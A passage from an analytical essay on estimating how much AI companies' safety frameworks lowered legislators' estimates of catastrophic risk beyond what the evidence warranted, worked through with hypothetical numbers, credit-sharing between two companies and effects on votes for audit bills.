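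A placebo outcome also can't separate the effect of safety work from that of government statements or publicity specifically about catastrophe, because these, like a safety framework, would not change worries about jobs. A placebo outcome is therefore most useful when combined with one of the other designs.

### Dividing the invented legislator's four points

The invented legislator lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 1% when the evidence supported a fall only to 4%. Suppose that a whole group of legislators read the companies' frameworks and that their average estimate fell in the same way. A similar group never encountered the frameworks, and its average fell from 5% to 2.5%. The effect of the safety work is the difference between the two falls:

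(5 − 1) − (5 − 2.5) = 1.5 percentage points

One of those points is warranted, because the frameworks lowered the supported risk by one point. The four-point fall therefore has three parts.

| Part of the fall | Cause | Warranted? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Company safety work | Yes |
| 0.5 points | Company safety work | No |
| 2.5 points | Other causes | No |

The warranted point comes from the frameworks because they are the only cause in the example that gave anyone a reason to worry less. Party loyalty and a rising share price did not make AI safer. If the other causes had included real evidence of safety, such as successful university research, some of their 2.5 points would be warranted too.

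The unwarranted part of the frameworks' effect is uncertain because the supported risk is uncertain. If the frameworks justified a fall of anywhere between zero and three points, the unwarranted part could be anywhere from 1.5 points down to zero.

The calculation also assumes that the second group had no contact with the frameworks at all. In practice its members might have heard about them from colleagues, lobbyists or the news. Let k be the strength of their exposure, where 0 means none and 1 means as much as the first group. If the effect is proportional to exposure, then

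effect of safety work = 1.5 ÷ (1 − k)

With k at 0.5, the safety work lowered the first group's estimate by three points. It also lowered the second group's estimate by 1.5 points, a drop that was wrongly attributed to other causes in the simple comparison.

| Exposure of the comparison group (k) | Fall caused by safety work | Unwarranted part of that fall | Fall from other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
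| 0 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 0.25 | 2 points | 1 point | 2 points |
| 0.5 | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| 0.625 | 4 points | 3 points | 0 points |

The unwarranted total remains three points throughout, but the share due to safety work rises from one-sixth to all of it. A k above 0.625 would mean that the other causes had made legislators more worried, which is possible after a summer of break-ins by AI agents. The analyst could estimate k by asking both groups factual questions about the frameworks, though people can get the impression that companies are careful without remembering any facts.

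Causes can also work together. A framework might calm legislators only if their party's leader praises it, and the praise might not calm them without the framework. Removing either would then remove the whole effect, so dividing the effect between them would be arbitrary.

### One company's share

Assigning part of the 1.5 points to a single company is harder when other companies copied its framework. Suppose there are only two companies. Either framework alone would lower legislators' estimates by 0.5 points, but the two together lower them by 1.5, because an industry-wide effort is more convincing. This would fit what Malhotra and colleagues found about voluntary environmental measures.

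If only B's framework had existed, legislators' estimates would have fallen by 0.5 points instead of 1.5, so A's framework made a difference of one point. By the same reasoning, so did B's. These contributions add up to two points, which is more than the total fall. One solution is to average each company's contribution over the two orders in which the frameworks could have been introduced. The first framework adds 0.5 points and the second adds 1, so each company gets credit for 0.75.

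That treats the companies as equals, but B may have published only because A did. If there is a 60% chance that B would otherwise have written nothing, then without A there is a 60% chance of losing the whole 1.5 points and a 40% chance of losing one. A's expected effect is

0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.3 points

The 0.75 is a reasonable way to divide responsibility between the two companies, while the 1.3 is an estimate of what would have happened without A. An analyst should say which question they are answering. Similar wording and dates can suggest that B copied A, but B may also have been responding to a government request, such as the one that led sixteen companies to promise frameworks at Seoul.

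The company that started the practice may not have caused the unwarranted part of the reassurance. Suppose A's safeguards lowered the supported risk by 0.9 points and B's by only 0.1. If each company gets 0.75 points of the reassurance, A gets 0.15 points less than its safety work justified and B gets 0.65 more, which leaves the original net excess of 0.5. B copied A's document without doing most of the safety work behind it, and benefited from A's reputation.

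### From a lower estimate to a missing precaution

A legislator's mistaken belief may have no practical effect. Suppose a bill would require outside audits of AI companies, and each legislator supports it only if they think the chance of catastrophe is above some minimum. The other causes alone would bring the hypothetical legislator's estimate to 2.5%. The warranted effect of the safety work brings it to 1.5%, and the unwarranted effect then brings it to 1%.

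| Minimum risk for supporting audits | At 2.5% | At 1.5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Opposes | Opposes | Opposes |
| 2% | Supports | Opposes | Opposes |
| 1.2% | Supports | Supports | Opposes |
| 0.5% | Supports | Supports | Supports |

At the supported figure of 4%, the legislator would vote for audits in every row. The half-point drop caused by unwarranted reassurance from safety work changes the vote only when the legislator's minimum is between 1% and 1.5%, as in the third row. In the first row, other causes had already lowered the legislator's estimate enough to lose the vote. In the last row, the legislator supports audits even though their estimate is far too low.

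*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it. Trust in technology firms was not significantly associated with support, which is another reason not to treat trust as a measure of reassurance. The study compared different people, so it does not show that someone who becomes less worried will change their mind about regulation.

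People can also give up a precaution without becoming less worried. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 57% of voters wanted to ban a local data centre if there were no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards, support for a ban fell to 38%. Some of the voters who stopped supporting a ban may have thought the safeguards made AI less dangerous, but others may have disliked the ban and welcomed a compromise. The safeguards were also mandatory, and the same voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

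An analyst could look for a link between company safety work and a missing precaution by asking the same officials every year how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether they would vote for a specified bill. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* used survey waves in 2022 and 2023, so repeated surveys of policymakers are practical. If an official's estimate fell and they withdrew support for audits, the analyst could ask why, then check the answer against drafts, votes and letters from the same period.
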